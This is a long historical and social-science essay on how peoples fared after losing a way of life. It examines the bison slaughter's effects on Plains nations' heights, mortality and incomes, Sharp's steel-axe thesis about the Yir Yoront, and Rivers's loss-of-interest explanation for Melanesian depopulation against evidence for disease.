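Feir and colleagues count a nation as exposed to the slaughter if its territory overlapped the herds' range in 1870 and anthropologists listed bison among its main foods. They need the second condition because some peoples, such as the Mandan of what is now North Dakota, lived among the herds but mostly farmed. This gives them 23 exposed nations and 106 that never relied on the bison.

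There are no good income figures for these peoples before 1900, so the economists use height, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. They draw on nearly 9,000 records from a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas, which measured Native Americans between 1889 and 1903.

Simply comparing heights would be misleading because the bison nations differed from the others in many ways. For example, they were more often nomadic and lived on flatter land. The economists therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that adults born before the slaughter average 172 cm in a bison nation and 169 cm in a fishing nation, and that ten-year-olds born after it average 130 cm in both. The bison nation's lead is 3 cm among the adults and zero among the children, so the estimated effect of the slaughter is the change in that lead, 0 − 3 = −3 cm. Comparing only the ten-year-olds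 would wrongly suggest that the slaughter did no harm.

This calculation is right only if the lead would have stayed at 3 cm without the slaughter. Nobody can observe that, but the economists found that heights in the two groups of nations had moved roughly in parallel among people born between 1850 and 1870. A 3 cm lead among adults would also be somewhat smaller among ten-year-olds, even in good times, so they repeated the calculation using each person's distance from a modern height norm for their age and sex. They still found a decline.

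### Shorter children and more deaths

Before the slaughter, men in the bison nations averaged 171 cm and men in the other nations 169 cm, and the difference among women was similar. *Buffalo slaughter left lasting impact on Indigenous peoples, economics study finds* (Clark, 2023), an Emory University press release, gives the height of the bison nations' men as around six feet, but 171 cm is under five feet eight. The economists take 1886 as the first year without bison food, because pemmican, a mixture of dried meat, fat and berries, could last about three years. Among people born after that, the bison nations had lost 2 to 3 cm relative to the others, which was nearly all of their height advantage.

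Everyone born after 1886 was 17 or younger when Boas's team finished measuring, so the main result is about children and teenagers, some of whom may have caught up later. But the shortest and weakest children may have died before anyone measured them, in which case the true loss of height was larger. The economists estimate a loss of between 2.0 and 3.5 cm if the children who died would have been fairly short.

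Child mortality was higher in the bison nations. In the 1900 census, mothers there reported that 76 per cent of their children had survived, against 83 per cent elsewhere. After adjusting for differences in geography, culture and contact with settlers, the economists put the gap at about 10 percentage points for all mothers who reached childbearing age after the slaughter began, and about 16 points, the study's headline figure, for those born after it began.

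The census evidence is weaker than the height evidence because there is no earlier census to compare it with. The bison nations might have lost more children than others even before 1870, though that seems unlikely because they were unusually tall then.

### Work and income

In the 1900 census, 52 per cent of men aged 20 to 65 in the bison nations reported an occupation, against 87 per cent in the other nations. This raw gap of 35 points shrinks to 19 once the economists allow for geography, culture and colonial history, and 19 is the best figure to quote. Their introduction gives 26 points, which matches none of their tables. That figure is probably left over from a draft, since it also appears in the draft by Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022) and in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of that draft, *The Loss of the Bison and the Well-Being of Indigenous Nations* (2022).

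The gap was almost as wide for men born after 1871, most of whom could have done little or no bison hunting as adults. So the problem was not just that old hunters were unable or unwilling to change.

The economists could track for longer whether men named any industry they worked in. With fewer adjustments, men from the bison nations were 30 percentage points less likely than other Native men to name one in 1900, 18 points less likely in 1910 and 10 points less likely in 1930. Many men therefore found work again, but much of it was on farms. By 1930 men from the bison nations were about as likely as other Native men to work in agriculture, but 11 points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction, which generally paid better.

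Between 1945 and 2019, income per person on the reservations of bison nations remained about 25 per cent lower than on other reservations. (The economists estimate the gap on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion gives 22 per cent.) The difference was about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, on reservations where the average income was under $12,000.

Feir and colleagues test several other explanations for this gap, including that the bison nations had worse farmland, suffered more in the Dust Bowl of the 1930s or had less self-government. They also test the Dawes Act of 1887, under which the government split reservations into individual plots, some of which now have hundreds of owners. The gap stays between 22 and 25 per cent on their scale whichever of these they allow for. Dividing the land may still have done harm, but it doesn't explain why bison nations are poorer than other Native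 nations, which went through it too.

The gap falls to about 17 per cent after allowing for the history of colonisation, including when railways arrived, when nations gave up land and how densely settlers lived nearby. This estimate is imprecise enough that chance is harder to rule out. The slaughter still looks like the most likely cause, but some of the gap may be due to the way settlers took over the Plains.

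### Credit and the right to leave

The bison nations had trouble changing their work or moving away, the two ways economists expect people to recover from the loss of an industry.

Cattle ranching was the obvious new use for their land and skills, but it took capital, and the government agents who ran the reservations often resisted it. The Bureau of Indian Affairs paid for seed and farm tools instead. Anyone who wanted to do something other than farm needed a loan, and few banks were nearby.

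The economists use the distance from each reservation to the nearest bank in 1870 as a measure of early access to credit. Among bison nations, those farther from a bank had lower incomes more than a century later. Each doubling of the distance widened their income gap with other nations by roughly ten percentage points. By 1930 their men were also more likely to work in farming and less likely to work in industry. This evidence is suggestive, but the income result falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and it weakens further after accounting for local population. A bank in 1870 also suggests that settlers were already doing business nearby, which may have helped in ways unrelated to loans. The economists compare reservations equally far from a city, which only partly addresses this problem.

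Leaving the reservation was also hard, because Native Americans generally needed an agent's permission and agents discouraged it. The Indian Citizenship Act of 1924 granted free movement to those born after it, but Congress did not confirm the right more generally until 1940. For the first two generations after the slaughter, a man who could not find work on the reservation could not freely move elsewhere to look for it.

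It is less clear that confinement explains the poverty of later generations. In the 1950s the government began encouraging Native people to move to cities, but the counties containing bison reservations did not lose people overall. Many who moved met new hardships and came back. In 2019 Feir and colleagues found that the income gap was smaller for members of bison nations who lived away from Native homelands, but the difference was too uncertain to show that moving had helped.

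### Fast and slow losses

Some nations lost their bison gradually, over the 140 years before 1870, and others lost them in the final slaughter. Feir and colleagues compared the two groups in a 2019 version of their paper, but not in the published version. In nations that lost the herds quickly, height fell by 5 to 9 cm relative to nations that lost them slowly, and about 5 per cent fewer children survived. In 2000, incomes on the reservations of nations that lost the bison slowly were about 20 per cent lower than on those of nations that never relied on the bison. On the reservations of nations that lost them quickly, incomes were about 40 per cent lower.

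The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The height figures are based on small numbers of people and change depending on how the branches of the Sioux and Ojibwe are classified. The nations that lost the bison slowly also tended to live where bison were scarcer and people hunted deer and other game as well. They may have done better because they had more time, or because they had never depended as much on bison.

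According to the 2019 version, children in bison nations that had also grown crops before the slaughter seem to have lost about as much height as children in other bison nations, so farming did little to protect them from the first years of hunger. But by 2000, long experience of farming had offset up to 90 per cent of the income loss.

### Hunger and lost purpose

These findings make it harder to explain what happened on the Plains only as a loss of meaning. Lear's argument is about people who no longer knew what counted as a good life. A child born in 1888 had never known the old life, and was short because of hunger or illness. Despair may have made some parents less able to care for their children, but hunger is enough to explain most of the lost height and probably many of the deaths. We can't tell from the census whether a man who reported no occupation in 1900 saw no work worth doing,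 or wanted to raise cattle and couldn't get a loan.

The farming nations kept both a skill and a role, so comparing them with the hunting nations can't show which mattered more to their success. The government was willing to pay for their skill, which fits the economic explanation. But farming was also presumably respected work in nations that had always farmed, while many people in the hunting nations abhorred it.

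Feir and colleagues looked for psychological damage in death records from 1988. They found higher suicide rates in the nations that had lost the bison quickly, but no clear difference in deaths from homicide, alcohol or diabetes. They also counted news stories and found more reports of conflict within the governments of bison nations. They suggested that trauma passed from one generation to the next might partly explain why these nations had stayed poor, but called the evidence "only suggestive". That seems right, since the suicide rates are for small communities in a single year, about a century after the slaughter, and poverty could instead have caused the suicides.

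The published study leaves this material out. When the study appeared, Jones told Clark that the bison were also cultural and spiritual symbols, and that the psychological impact of losing them was a part of the story the paper "didn't get to tell". The economists were already studying whether trauma had affected the bison nations' later incomes, but they do not seem to have published the results yet.

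## Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

The Plains case is hard to interpret because the bison nations lost their food along with their hunt. The Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of Cape York Peninsula in northern Queensland, still lived by hunting, fishing and gathering in the 1930s, but missionaries were giving them steel axes, which were better than their stone ones. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who had lived among them for thirteen months without seeing another white man, argued in *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952) that these gifts were undoing their whole social order.

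### Who could say "my axe"

Women used the stone axe more than anyone. Over a lifetime, a woman cut several tons of firewood, which kept off mosquitoes and cold at night. But only men made and owned axes. A woman who needed one asked her husband, or her father or older brother if she had no husband at hand, and soon returned it in good condition. Boys and young men also borrowed from a father or older brother. A man might say "my axe", but a woman or child always said "your axe" or "his axe".

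No two Yir Yoront dealt with each other as exact equals, and every loan of an axe reminded both people which of them was senior. Men also owned the spears and fire-making sticks, but women never borrowed those. Sharp therefore thought that everyone learned more from the axe than from men's other possessions that men ranked above women and the old above the young.

The men themselves depended on trade for axe heads, because their flat country had no suitable stone. The heads came from quarries 650 km to the south, through a long line of trading partners who treated each other as a kind of brother. Spears tipped with stingray barbs went the other way. A Yir Yoront man gave a dozen spears for one axe head, while 240 km further south a single spear was enough. Partners mostly met in the dry season, when hundreds of people gathered for initiations and other ceremonies, and a man might try to get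 a year's supply of axe heads there.

The axe also had a place in myth. Each of about two dozen clans had totems, which were animals, objects or activities that myths connected with the clan's ancestors. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. Any man could make one, but only men of that clan could display one or mime its use in ceremonies. The Yir Yoront believed that their ancestors had settled how the world should be and that people should live as they had. Sharp's best example is the bark canoe. People 70 km to the north had canoes, and the materials grew locally, but the Yir Yoront went on crossing crocodile-infested rivers by clinging to a log because, they explained, their ancestors had had no canoes.

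### What the gifts changed

In 1915 Anglicans opened a mission about three days' walk to the south. They sold steel axes, paid people with them and gave them away at Christmas parties, especially to visitors they thought deserving. Many older men distrusted white people and stayed away, so a man might own only a stone axe while his wife and sons had steel ones.

A woman called her steel axe "my" axe, which she had never said of a stone one, and her husband might now have to ask to borrow it. Trading partnerships weakened because a partner who lived near the mission could get steel without waiting for spears, and might give an axe to a girlfriend instead of passing it along the chain of trading partners. Men then had less reason to go to the yearly gatherings, and Sharp says those who went enjoyed them less. Some men offered their wives to near strangers in return for steel axes.

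Finally, no myth settled which clan the steel axe belonged with. It belonged with the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan as an axe, but with the Corpse clan as a white man's thing, because that clan's totems included ghosts, and people thought of ghosts as white. Sharp thought that as such puzzles multiplied, people would begin to suspect that the origin myths were wrong, and that everything that depended on the myths would then collapse.

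The steel axe was only a modest improvement on the stone one. It lasted longer and did some jobs better, but Sharp saw no rise in the standard of living, and people spent any time they saved asleep. Men who had relied on their own skill and on partners they knew now relied on missionaries whose favours they could not predict. White people also expected one person to give orders to a whole group, which the Yir Yoront found strange. If a white man put an Aboriginal man in charge of a gang digging post holes, only the men junior to that man would work, while those senior to him slept.

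It is unclear how much of this Sharp saw himself. He heard women say "my" when talking about their axes, but he often describes what a man "might" do rather than what a particular man did. He wrote the piece as a teaching case, in which students had to forecast the effects of the axe before reading his analysis, and this may explain why his chain of causes and effects is so neat. He also admitted that many other things were changing at the same time and that he couldn't isolate the effects of the axe.

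The step from axe to myth seems the weakest in Sharp's argument. If the Yir Yoront rejected the canoe because no myth provided for it, they should have rejected the steel axe too. Sharp answers that European goods had become too common to ignore. But in that case people could use something every day without having a myth for it, and it is not clear why the lack of one should have made the rest of their beliefs collapse.

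### The evidence of demoralisation

Sharp wrote of a "mental and moral void" that foreshadowed the collapse of Yir Yoront culture and perhaps the extinction of the people. For those still in the bush, this was mostly a forecast. He found mixed feelings about European goods in their dreams and new myths. He thought life had become less interesting to them, but not to the point of suicide, which was a foreign idea to them. At the mission, old men stole his toothpaste to use in sorcery against the staff and some of the younger men. Sharp saw this as an attempt to win back lost power. That is plausible, but it suggests the old men were angry rather than apathetic.

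Sharp had seen apathy further south, on cattle stations and at the edges of frontier towns, where he thought that Aboriginal people's old values were "simply dead". He treated these people as a later stage of what was happening to the Yir Yoront. Both groups had steel axes, but the southerners also lived on land that cattlemen had taken over, and many worked for stations that turned most of them out each wet season to fend for themselves. If the Yir Yoront, who still had their own land, were lively despite having steel axes, the loss of land looks like a more likely cause of the southerners' apathy. Sharp could reply that the southerners had had European goods for longer, and his evidence can't rule out that explanation.

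Violence is another confounder. In 1864 men driving cattle up the peninsula shot about thirty Aboriginal people, whom Sharp took to be the Yir Yoront's immediate ancestors. Some time after 1900, cattlemen on an expedition to the Coleman River shot a number of Yir Yoront men and women. Sharp believed that a government reserve had since given the people a generation to recover, and he found no reference to the 1864 killings in hundreds of interviews, dreams and myths. But people remembered the killings after 1900. Older men's experience of white violence was one reason they avoided the mission and so did not get steel axes. The violence therefore helped cause the reversal that Sharp attributed to the axe.

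In a 1940 study, described by the anthropologist John Taylor (1984) in *Of acts and axes*, Sharp found that the bush and mission populations were shrinking at the same rate. He blamed contact with European culture rather than disease. The equal rates don't fit his theory very well, because the mission population had much more contact with that culture and should have shrunk faster.

### What John Taylor found

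Many readers mistook Sharp's forecast for a report of something that had already happened. By the early 1940s nearly all the bush people had moved to either the older mission, now called Kowanyama, or a new one that the Anglicans founded at Edward River in 1938. To find out what had happened to them, John Taylor worked at Edward River between 1968 and 1975 and returned in 1988.

The mission's records seemed to confirm the forecast. Sharp had hoped that missionaries would help people build a new system of beliefs, and by 1967 the church had baptised some 270 people at Edward River. The state government took over the settlement that year. When Taylor arrived in 1968, attendance at services had fallen sharply, and adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation. He could link the sacred sites he mapped to those on Sharp's maps. Women still had to borrow axes from the men,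 who owned them.

The myths had come to account for Europeans, as Taylor shows in *Goods and Gods*. In one he recorded in 1969, God tries to teach the Old People to read. They find it too hard, so God takes back the books and guns and tells them to live by the spear. In another, two brothers set fire to a large hut full of sleeping people, and those who jump out unburnt become the first white people. Taylor thinks someone added this last detail to an older story.

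People also invented ceremonies. They had always abandoned a hut after a death, but they could not abandon the houses the government began to build. So they devised the "house opening", which combined Torres Strait Islander-style dances with parts of the old initiation dances. After the ceremony, another family could move into the dead person's house.

Taylor traces Sharp's mistake to a list of more than 220 totems belonging to a single clan of about forty people. The list included emotions and parts of the body, which suggested that Yir Yoront myth had to account for almost everything. If so, many new objects arriving at once might well overwhelm it. Taylor could not find lists nearly as long. He concluded that totems mainly stood for mythical events at particular places, and that these events justified a clan's claim to its land. So nobody needed a local myth for every European object,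 and people assumed that Europeans had their own myths. When drink caused trouble, they said, "We don't have the story for that thing." Taylor's account fits what happened better than Sharp's does, but he never collected a list from the clan Sharp had used, so he could not say whether that clan was unusual or had forgotten most of its totems.

His remark about drink also partly supports Sharp. People did feel that they did not know how to use a thing properly without a story, even if they thought someone else had the story.

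Taylor's fieldwork is not a perfect test. Most of the remaining bush Yir Yoront had gone to Kowanyama, so he mainly studied their neighbours, although Sharp had worked with some of those groups too and meant his conclusions to cover them. Some customs had also ended. The last initiation took place in 1946, and people no longer performed the rites meant to keep game and plants plentiful, since most of their food came from the store. The great gatherings had declined, as Sharp expected, but settled life under missionaries could have caused that even without steel axes.

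By 1988 Edward River also had widespread alcohol abuse, rape, neglected children and fights that sometimes ended in killings. Steel axes are an unlikely cause, even if someone who agreed with Sharp might see these problems as a late form of the demoralisation he predicted. The community had by then lived through half a century of missionaries and managers and, more recently, alcohol, and Taylor does not trace the causes. The Yir Yoront did not disappear. In 2014 the Federal Court of Australia, in *Daphney on behalf of the Kowanyama People v State of Queensland*, considered an agreement to recognise the land rights of the Kowanyama People and named the Yir Yoront among them.

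### When nobody has to ask

Sharp's account of borrowing is still useful because it shows how a tool can weaken a respected role without taking away anyone's skill, even while making everybody's work a little easier. Older Yir Yoront men's skill at making axes had brought them deference partly because other people had to ask to use their axes. Once a wife had her own, she had one less reason to defer, although the men were as good at making axes as ever and nobody had told women to stop respecting their husbands. Institutions may similarly stop listening to people they no longer need.

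Who received the axes mattered more than what they were made of. Steel axes had probably reached the Yir Yoront through the old trading lines long before the missionaries came, and while they came only that way, older men could presumably control them as they had controlled stone ones. Some peoples saw the danger in advance. *The Revolution of the Ax*, on iron tools in South America, reports that the Conibo, who wanted a monopoly, threatened to kill their missionary if he kept distributing tools.

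Others gained from the older men's loss. Sharp says women and boys readily accepted their new freedom. He adds that it left them "confused and insecure", but he gives much less evidence for the confusion than for the freedom.

Seniority did not collapse either. Taylor does not explain how men at Edward River came to own the axes again, or whether they had ever stopped owning them. But before the settlement, senior people had also controlled access to land, arranged marriages and led ceremonies, so others had reasons besides the axe to defer to them. Charles Taylor argued that when the parts of a people's way of life are closely connected, they have little to fall back on if one part fails. Among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours, the connections may have helped, because authority that rested on several kinds of dependence could survive the loss of one.

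The Yir Yoront lost much of their self-rule, partly by choice. Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp saw in the 1930s was mainly about getting a regular supply of European goods, and that people solved the problem by inviting the Anglicans to found a mission. In the 1970s they still believed the settlement could not run without white staff. They would not let one Aboriginal person command others beyond what kinship allowed, so Aboriginal foremen and councillors had little authority and outsiders kept control. State law also gave the white manager wide powers, so it is hard to know how much a different attitude to authority would have changed.

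## Pacific islanders said to have died from loss of the will to live

Long before Sharp feared that the Yir Yoront might die out, others had feared the same for Pacific islanders. Populations on many islands had been shrinking since European ships began to visit, and some observers concluded that the islanders were dying because they no longer had anything to live for. If these observers were right, a people can die out from losing its way of life, even if it still has its food and land.

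In 1888 the novelist Robert Louis Stevenson sailed to the Marquesas, now part of French Polynesia, where some valleys were almost empty. Stevenson (1908) recounts in *In the South Seas* that smallpox and tuberculosis had killed many Marquesans, but he thought that despondency mattered too. He compared island groups and argued that peoples survived where their lives had changed least and died out where they had changed most, whether the changes were good or bad in themselves. Disease could also explain this pattern, because the islands that changed most were usually those where most ships called, and the ships brought diseases. The book came out after Stevenson's death, and Ratnapalan (2007) finds that its editor altered the meaning of what he wrote, so it may not give his considered view.

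### What Rivers found on Simbo

W. H. R. Rivers, a physician, psychologist and self-taught anthropologist, tried to support the idea with numbers. He was one of three British scholars who did fieldwork in the Solomon Islands in 1908, which Hviding and Berg describe in *The Ethnographic Experiment in Island Melanesia*. He spent several months on Simbo, a small island he called Eddystone. During the First World War he treated British officers for shell-shock, and in 1922 he published his explanation of why the people of Melanesia, the island region that includes the Solomons, were disappearing.

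In *The Psychological Factor*, Rivers (1922) wrote that colonial magistrates and missionaries had banned customs without finding out what part they played in people's lives. His main example was head-hunting. The people of Simbo needed human heads as offerings to the ghosts of their ancestors when they built a chief's house, finished a canoe or buried a chief. A raid took a few weeks and the fighting often only a few hours, but the preparations could take years. People built new canoes, held feasts and rites at each stage, and grew crops and raised pigs for the feasts. When the British stopped the raids, they also removed the reason for most of this work. Rivers thought that the islanders then lost interest in life, and that this increased deaths and reduced births.

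His argument about deaths started from reports he often heard from Europeans who had lived long in Melanesia that people who seemed healthy would die after a day or two of some trivial illness. He thought magic helped explain this. In his view, Melanesians who believed that an enemy had put a spell on them, or that they had broken a taboo, could sicken and die within hours or days. If a belief could kill people who wanted to live, he reasoned, disease would easily kill people who had stopped caring. He knew that Europeans had brought measles, dysentery, influenza and probably tuberculosis, but he called these only the immediate causes of death and thought that loss of interest made them so deadly.

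He had better evidence for births. He asked islanders to name their relatives as far back as they could remember, and counted the children of each marriage. Two generations before the youngest adults, 207 marriages on Simbo had produced 447 children, or about 2.2 each. In the next generation, 295 marriages produced 379 children, or about 1.3 each, and the share of marriages without children rose from 19.4 to 46.1 per cent. It was 52.7 per cent among the youngest couples, though some of them would have children later. Samples from Vella Lavella, a larger island nearby, showed a similar fall.

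Rivers then ruled out the usual explanations. Simbo had no record of a very severe epidemic and had never had a white missionary. Its people drank little alcohol, and few had left to work on plantations. Both main venereal diseases existed there but seemed to him to have done little harm. People throughout Melanesia knew how to cause abortions and had methods they believed prevented conception, so he concluded that couples were choosing not to have children. He reported that they asked why they should bring children into the world "only to work for the white man".

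Rivers also pointed to two kinds of place where people were thriving. In some, they had fought off the Europeans and kept their old way of life, and in others they had taken up Christianity with enthusiasm. He thought that both groups still had something to live for. But the first group had also met fewer Europeans, and so had been exposed to fewer of their diseases, and missions often brought some medical care and new rules about sex.

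### Couples who could not have children

Later researchers accept the evidence from Rivers's genealogies that births on Simbo fell steeply, but they doubt that couples chose to have fewer children. Rivers had dismissed venereal disease because he saw few people ill with it, but gonorrhoea often causes no symptoms in women and can still scar the fallopian tubes, leaving a woman sterile. Neither the islanders nor a visiting doctor could easily have connected slight abdominal pain with childlessness years later.

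The geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith went back to Rivers's data in *Fertility and the Depopulation of Melanesia* (2006). He reconstructed population change on Simbo between 1790 and 1910 and concluded that the decline probably began before 1850. According to Ulijaszek's summary in *Population Change, Social Reproduction and Local Understandings of Fertility in Melanesia*, he attributed the decline to infectious diseases that Europeans had introduced, including sexually transmitted ones.

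The dates seriously weaken Rivers's explanation. The couples among whom childlessness more than doubled were a generation older than people who were already married in 1908, so most must have married before Britain's first resident commissioner took office in 1896. A ban on head-hunting can't explain why those marriages had been childless from the start. Rivers could have blamed earlier contact with traders and whalers for the loss of interest, but on Simbo he mainly blamed the ban.

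In his later *Population Decline in Island Melanesia* (2020), Bayliss-Smith argues that gonorrhoea in particular caused the sterility, and calls Rivers's evidence for a psychological cause weak. He compares islands with different sexual customs. On Simbo and Vella Lavella, young people had considerable sexual freedom, so an infection that sailors brought could spread widely before women had children. On Malaita and Guadalcanal, people expected brides to be virgins, and birth rates stayed high even though these islands also came under British rule. The comparison is suggestive, but the islands differed in other ways, and Rivers could have replied that Simbo had lost more when head-hunting ended. Parts of Malaita probably also lost many people.

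A doctor later tested the two explanations on the Tabar Islands, off New Ireland in what is now Papua New Guinea. In *Community Infertility in Papua New Guinea*, Scragg (2020) describes how he examined a population with widespread infertility to see whether the cause was psychological or venereal. He took medical histories, X-rayed women's fallopian tubes and examined men's semen under a microscope. Many women had blocked tubes and many men were sterile, mostly because of gonorrhoea. The islanders still wanted children. Older childless men wanted heirs so badly that they sought young partners, which spread the infection further. A programme at the same time gave everyone on the islands penicillin, and births rebounded.

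The rebound is slightly weaker evidence than the X-rays. Penicillin kills the bacteria but doesn't reopen a scarred tube, so the extra births must have come mostly from women the infection had not yet made sterile. Births were also rising, for other reasons, in places without Tabar's infertility. But loss of interest in life does not block fallopian tubes, so the examinations make Rivers's theory very unlikely for Tabar. Nobody examined the women of Simbo this way in 1908, so the case for gonorrhoea there is an inference, though a good one.

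### Epidemics, recruiters and raids

On other islands, the population fell mainly because more people died. S. M. Lambert, a Rockefeller Foundation doctor who worked across the South Pacific between the world wars, argued in 1934 that introduced diseases were the main cause. The Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Demography* estimates that measles, which arrived on ships carrying labourers in the mid-1870s, may have reduced the population of some areas by a quarter to a third. Dysentery killed many people on Makira, in the eastern Solomons. Such diseases could kill many people within a few months in a population with no earlier exposure, whether or not they had lost the will to live.

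The size of the losses is often uncertain. Norma McArthur, a demographer who worked through the early records of several Pacific island groups in the 1960s, distrusted many of the explorers' and missionaries' population guesses and thought they exaggerated some declines. Visitors also took deserted villages as proof that the inhabitants had died, when some had only moved. Smaller declines don't help Rivers's argument, because they leave less for it to explain.

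Labour recruiting both lowered births and raised deaths. Scragg (1983) reports in *Lemankoa 1920-1980* that recruiters took 2,410 people from Buka, an island north of Bougainville, between 1887 and 1903, more than the number of adult men in the Buka islands in 1914. A labourer had less than an 80 per cent chance of coming home. In a review of Rivers's book, The Spectator (1923) complained that men were celibate during the years when they were fittest to raise children.

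The trade also spread gonorrhoea. In 1923 doctors examined labourers at Rabaul, a port in New Britain, and found the disease in 9.4 per cent of men starting a contract and 16.5 per cent of men finishing one (Riley 2000, *Lessons from Sexually Transmitted Disease Epidemics*). These were not necessarily the same men, but the difference is what we would expect if many caught it at work and then took it home.

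Raiding killed a great many people in the western and central Solomons and emptied large areas in the later nineteenth century, although Rivers thought that guns had killed few people in Melanesia. Rivers himself noted that head-hunters from Simbo and neighbouring Roviana had devastated the northern end of the island of Isabel. The ban on head-hunting, which he blamed for childlessness on Simbo, probably saved many lives on Isabel, where the raids had ended and the population had begun to grow by the 1920s.

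### Numbers that recovered without the old life

Population figures exist for Ontong Java, a remote atoll in the north of the Solomons, from before, during and after its decline. The anthropologist Ian Hogbin, who worked there in 1927 and 1928, estimated that 5,000 to 5,500 people lived there before contact with Europeans. The 1931 census counted 750, according to *Population and Density by Province*, which lists the atoll under its English name, Lord Howe. The population was lowest in 1939. A 1970 census counted 873 people in the atoll's two main settlements, and by 1986 the resident population was approaching its nineteenth-century level.

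These figures are hard to reconcile. Even at 3 per cent a year, about the national rate of growth, 873 people would have become only about 1,400 by 1986. The nineteenth-century level must therefore have been far below Hogbin's estimate, either because he guessed too high or because many people had died before anyone counted. Bayliss-Smith and Steibl (2026), in *Taro Swamps on Ontong Java Atoll*, calculate that the atoll could have fed from 2,450 to 6,195 people, depending on how much taro, a starchy root crop, they ate. Both Hogbin's figure and one half as large are therefore possible.

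Hogbin thought disease had killed so many islanders because they had a "state of mind which acquiesces in extinction". Bayliss-Smith's reanalysis of the data suggests that introduced infections, especially malaria, can largely explain the deaths. The population recovered after the atoll's isolation during the Second World War, fewer epidemics after the war, and a campaign against malaria in the 1960s.

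The old way of life did not return when the population recovered. Ontong Java's economy already centred on selling dried coconut, and after 1973 on selling sea cucumbers. Bayliss-Smith and Steibl estimate that taro supplied 29 per cent of dietary energy in 1970–71 and 18 per cent in 1986, when imported foods such as rice and flour supplied 51 per cent. Some old practices lasted, such as women exchanging taro puddings to mark a betrothal, but people depended on the old practices less and less while the population grew.

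The population of Simbo, in the western Solomons, also began to recover in the mid-twentieth century, largely because better health care reduced deaths, although nobody had brought back head-hunting. *Population of Provinces, Solomon Islands* puts the population of Western Province, which includes Simbo, at 8,474 in 1931 and 62,739 in 1999. Settlers from elsewhere account for some of this growth, but the population of the whole country also grew more than fourfold.

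These recoveries show that a people can grow without its old way of life. They don't refute Rivers by themselves, because he never thought the old life had to return. He expected any strong new interest to work, Christianity above all.

Lemankoa, a village on Buka, is a better test of that idea. A priest lived nearby from 1922, but between 1927 and 1947 the population stayed at around 400, with 41.5 births and 40.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year. After 1947 a village health worker began giving out modern medicines, and over the next thirteen years deaths fell to 18.7 per 1,000 and births rose to 51.1. A new school and cocoa trees arrived in the same period, and nobody measured how enthusiastic the villagers were about Christianity. Still, the birth rate was already high before the medicines arrived, even though the island had lost control of its affairs and a large share of its young men,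 so the villagers seem to have lacked medicine rather than a reason to have children.

### The "dying race"

Many colonial officials regarded Pacific islanders as a dying race. Charles Woodford, the first resident commissioner of the Solomons, was convinced that the islands' people would soon die out. Yet in *The Solomon Islands* (1922), he admitted that without a census he couldn't be certain their numbers had fallen at all. When district officers began to count people more carefully in the 1920s, some officials backed away from their earlier predictions.

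The belief was convenient for governments. An administration that expects a people to die out has little reason to build hospitals for them, and it can treat their land as if it will soon be vacant. Officials could also blame the islanders for their own decline. The German administration's report for 1907–08 listed recruiting and disease among the causes of decline in the Bismarck Archipelago, but added "degeneration and in-breeding". Other writers blamed polygamy or marriage between cousins.

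Rivers argued against much of this. He found no good evidence that Melanesians had been dying out before Europeans came, and pointed out that few men had more than one wife. A government commission in Fiji had found that the cousin marriages in question produced more children than marriages between unrelated people. Rivers thought governments could reverse the decline. He suggested that officials might have persuaded the people of Simbo to offer the ghosts pigs' heads instead of human ones, and that canoe races might have given them a reason to keep building canoes. He wanted Melanesians to have a real share in running their islands' industries.

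His theory could still serve as an excuse. It directed attention to morale when people needed doctors, and Rivers gave improvements in housing, clothing and food "a mere mention" among his remedies. He called the fall in births "racial suicide", which blamed childless couples for what was probably an infection. He also said that Europeans had done harm unwittingly. Im Thurn (1922) wrote in the preface to the same book that Britain had taken control of much of the tropics "almost unintentionally". Bayliss-Smith suggests, in the Cambridge press release *Rivers beyond regeneration* (2014), that Rivers's work with traumatised soldiers led him to see colonised islanders as victims of a kind of shell-shock. That idea was more sympathetic than degeneration, but it explained their deaths no better.

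Governments had some means of treating venereal disease before penicillin. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, the medical officer Rayner Bellamy examined thousands of people every year and treated those who were infected. The share with visible signs of venereal disease fell from 5.2 per cent in 1908 to 1.4 per cent in 1915. But fear that islanders would die out could also lead officials to use force. Near Rabaul and at Kavieng, the Australian administration confined gonorrhoea patients in special hospitals, where more than 100 people died in the mid-1920s of beriberi, a disease caused by a poor diet.

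### Despair, births and care for the sick

Even if loss of interest in life did not depopulate the islands, despair may have made the decline worse. Some couples probably decided against having children whom they expected to work for white planters. People certainly knew of ways to end a pregnancy, and Rivers may have reported their reasons correctly. But he didn't count abortions, so we can't tell from his evidence how many births they prevented. Losing old customs could also increase births. Scragg thinks births rose at Lemankoa after 1947 partly because people abandoned their traditional methods of family planning.

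Despair may also have led to deaths if people stopped feeding and washing the sick. But the same neglect occurs in an epidemic when a whole household falls ill at once and nobody is well enough to fetch water. Riley writes that the communities from which recruiters took the most labourers became apathetic. Those communities had also lost many of their healthiest adults and had high rates of disease. Despair probably did some harm there, but no figures separate its effects from those of illness and the absence of healthy adults.

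### Can a person die from giving up?

Rivers claimed that belief in a spell could kill an individual. In 1942 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon collected reports of such deaths from several continents under the name "voodoo death". He proposed that extreme fear could keep the body in a state of emergency until blood pressure collapsed. One of his informants was Lambert, who had blamed disease for the decline of whole populations. At a mission in Queensland, Lambert had examined a man called Rob, who was very weak but had no fever or pain. Rob believed he would die because a sorcerer had pointed a bone at him. Lambert and the missionary threatened to cut off the sorcerer's food, and the sorcerer told Rob it had all been a mistake. Rob was back at work that evening.

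The case is good evidence that a belief can make someone seriously ill, but Rob did not die. In most of the fatal cases, nobody did the tests that would have ruled out poison or an undiagnosed disease. The victims may also have died of thirst. The psychiatrist Harry Eastwell, who worked in Arnhem Land in northern Australia, reported in 1982 that relatives sometimes began mourning a person they thought doomed and withheld water. If so, the belief still led to the death, but through other people's actions.

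John Leach, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, described a slower process in 2018. He called it "give-up-itis", a term from American prisoners in the Korean War. In survivors' accounts of prison camps and shipwrecks, he found people who withdrew from others, stopped looking after themselves, and finally stopped responding even to pain or hunger. Some then died within days, without an obvious physical cause. Leach suggested that a brain circuit involved in motivation had failed. He used no brain scans, and most of the prisoners were already starving, ill or injured.

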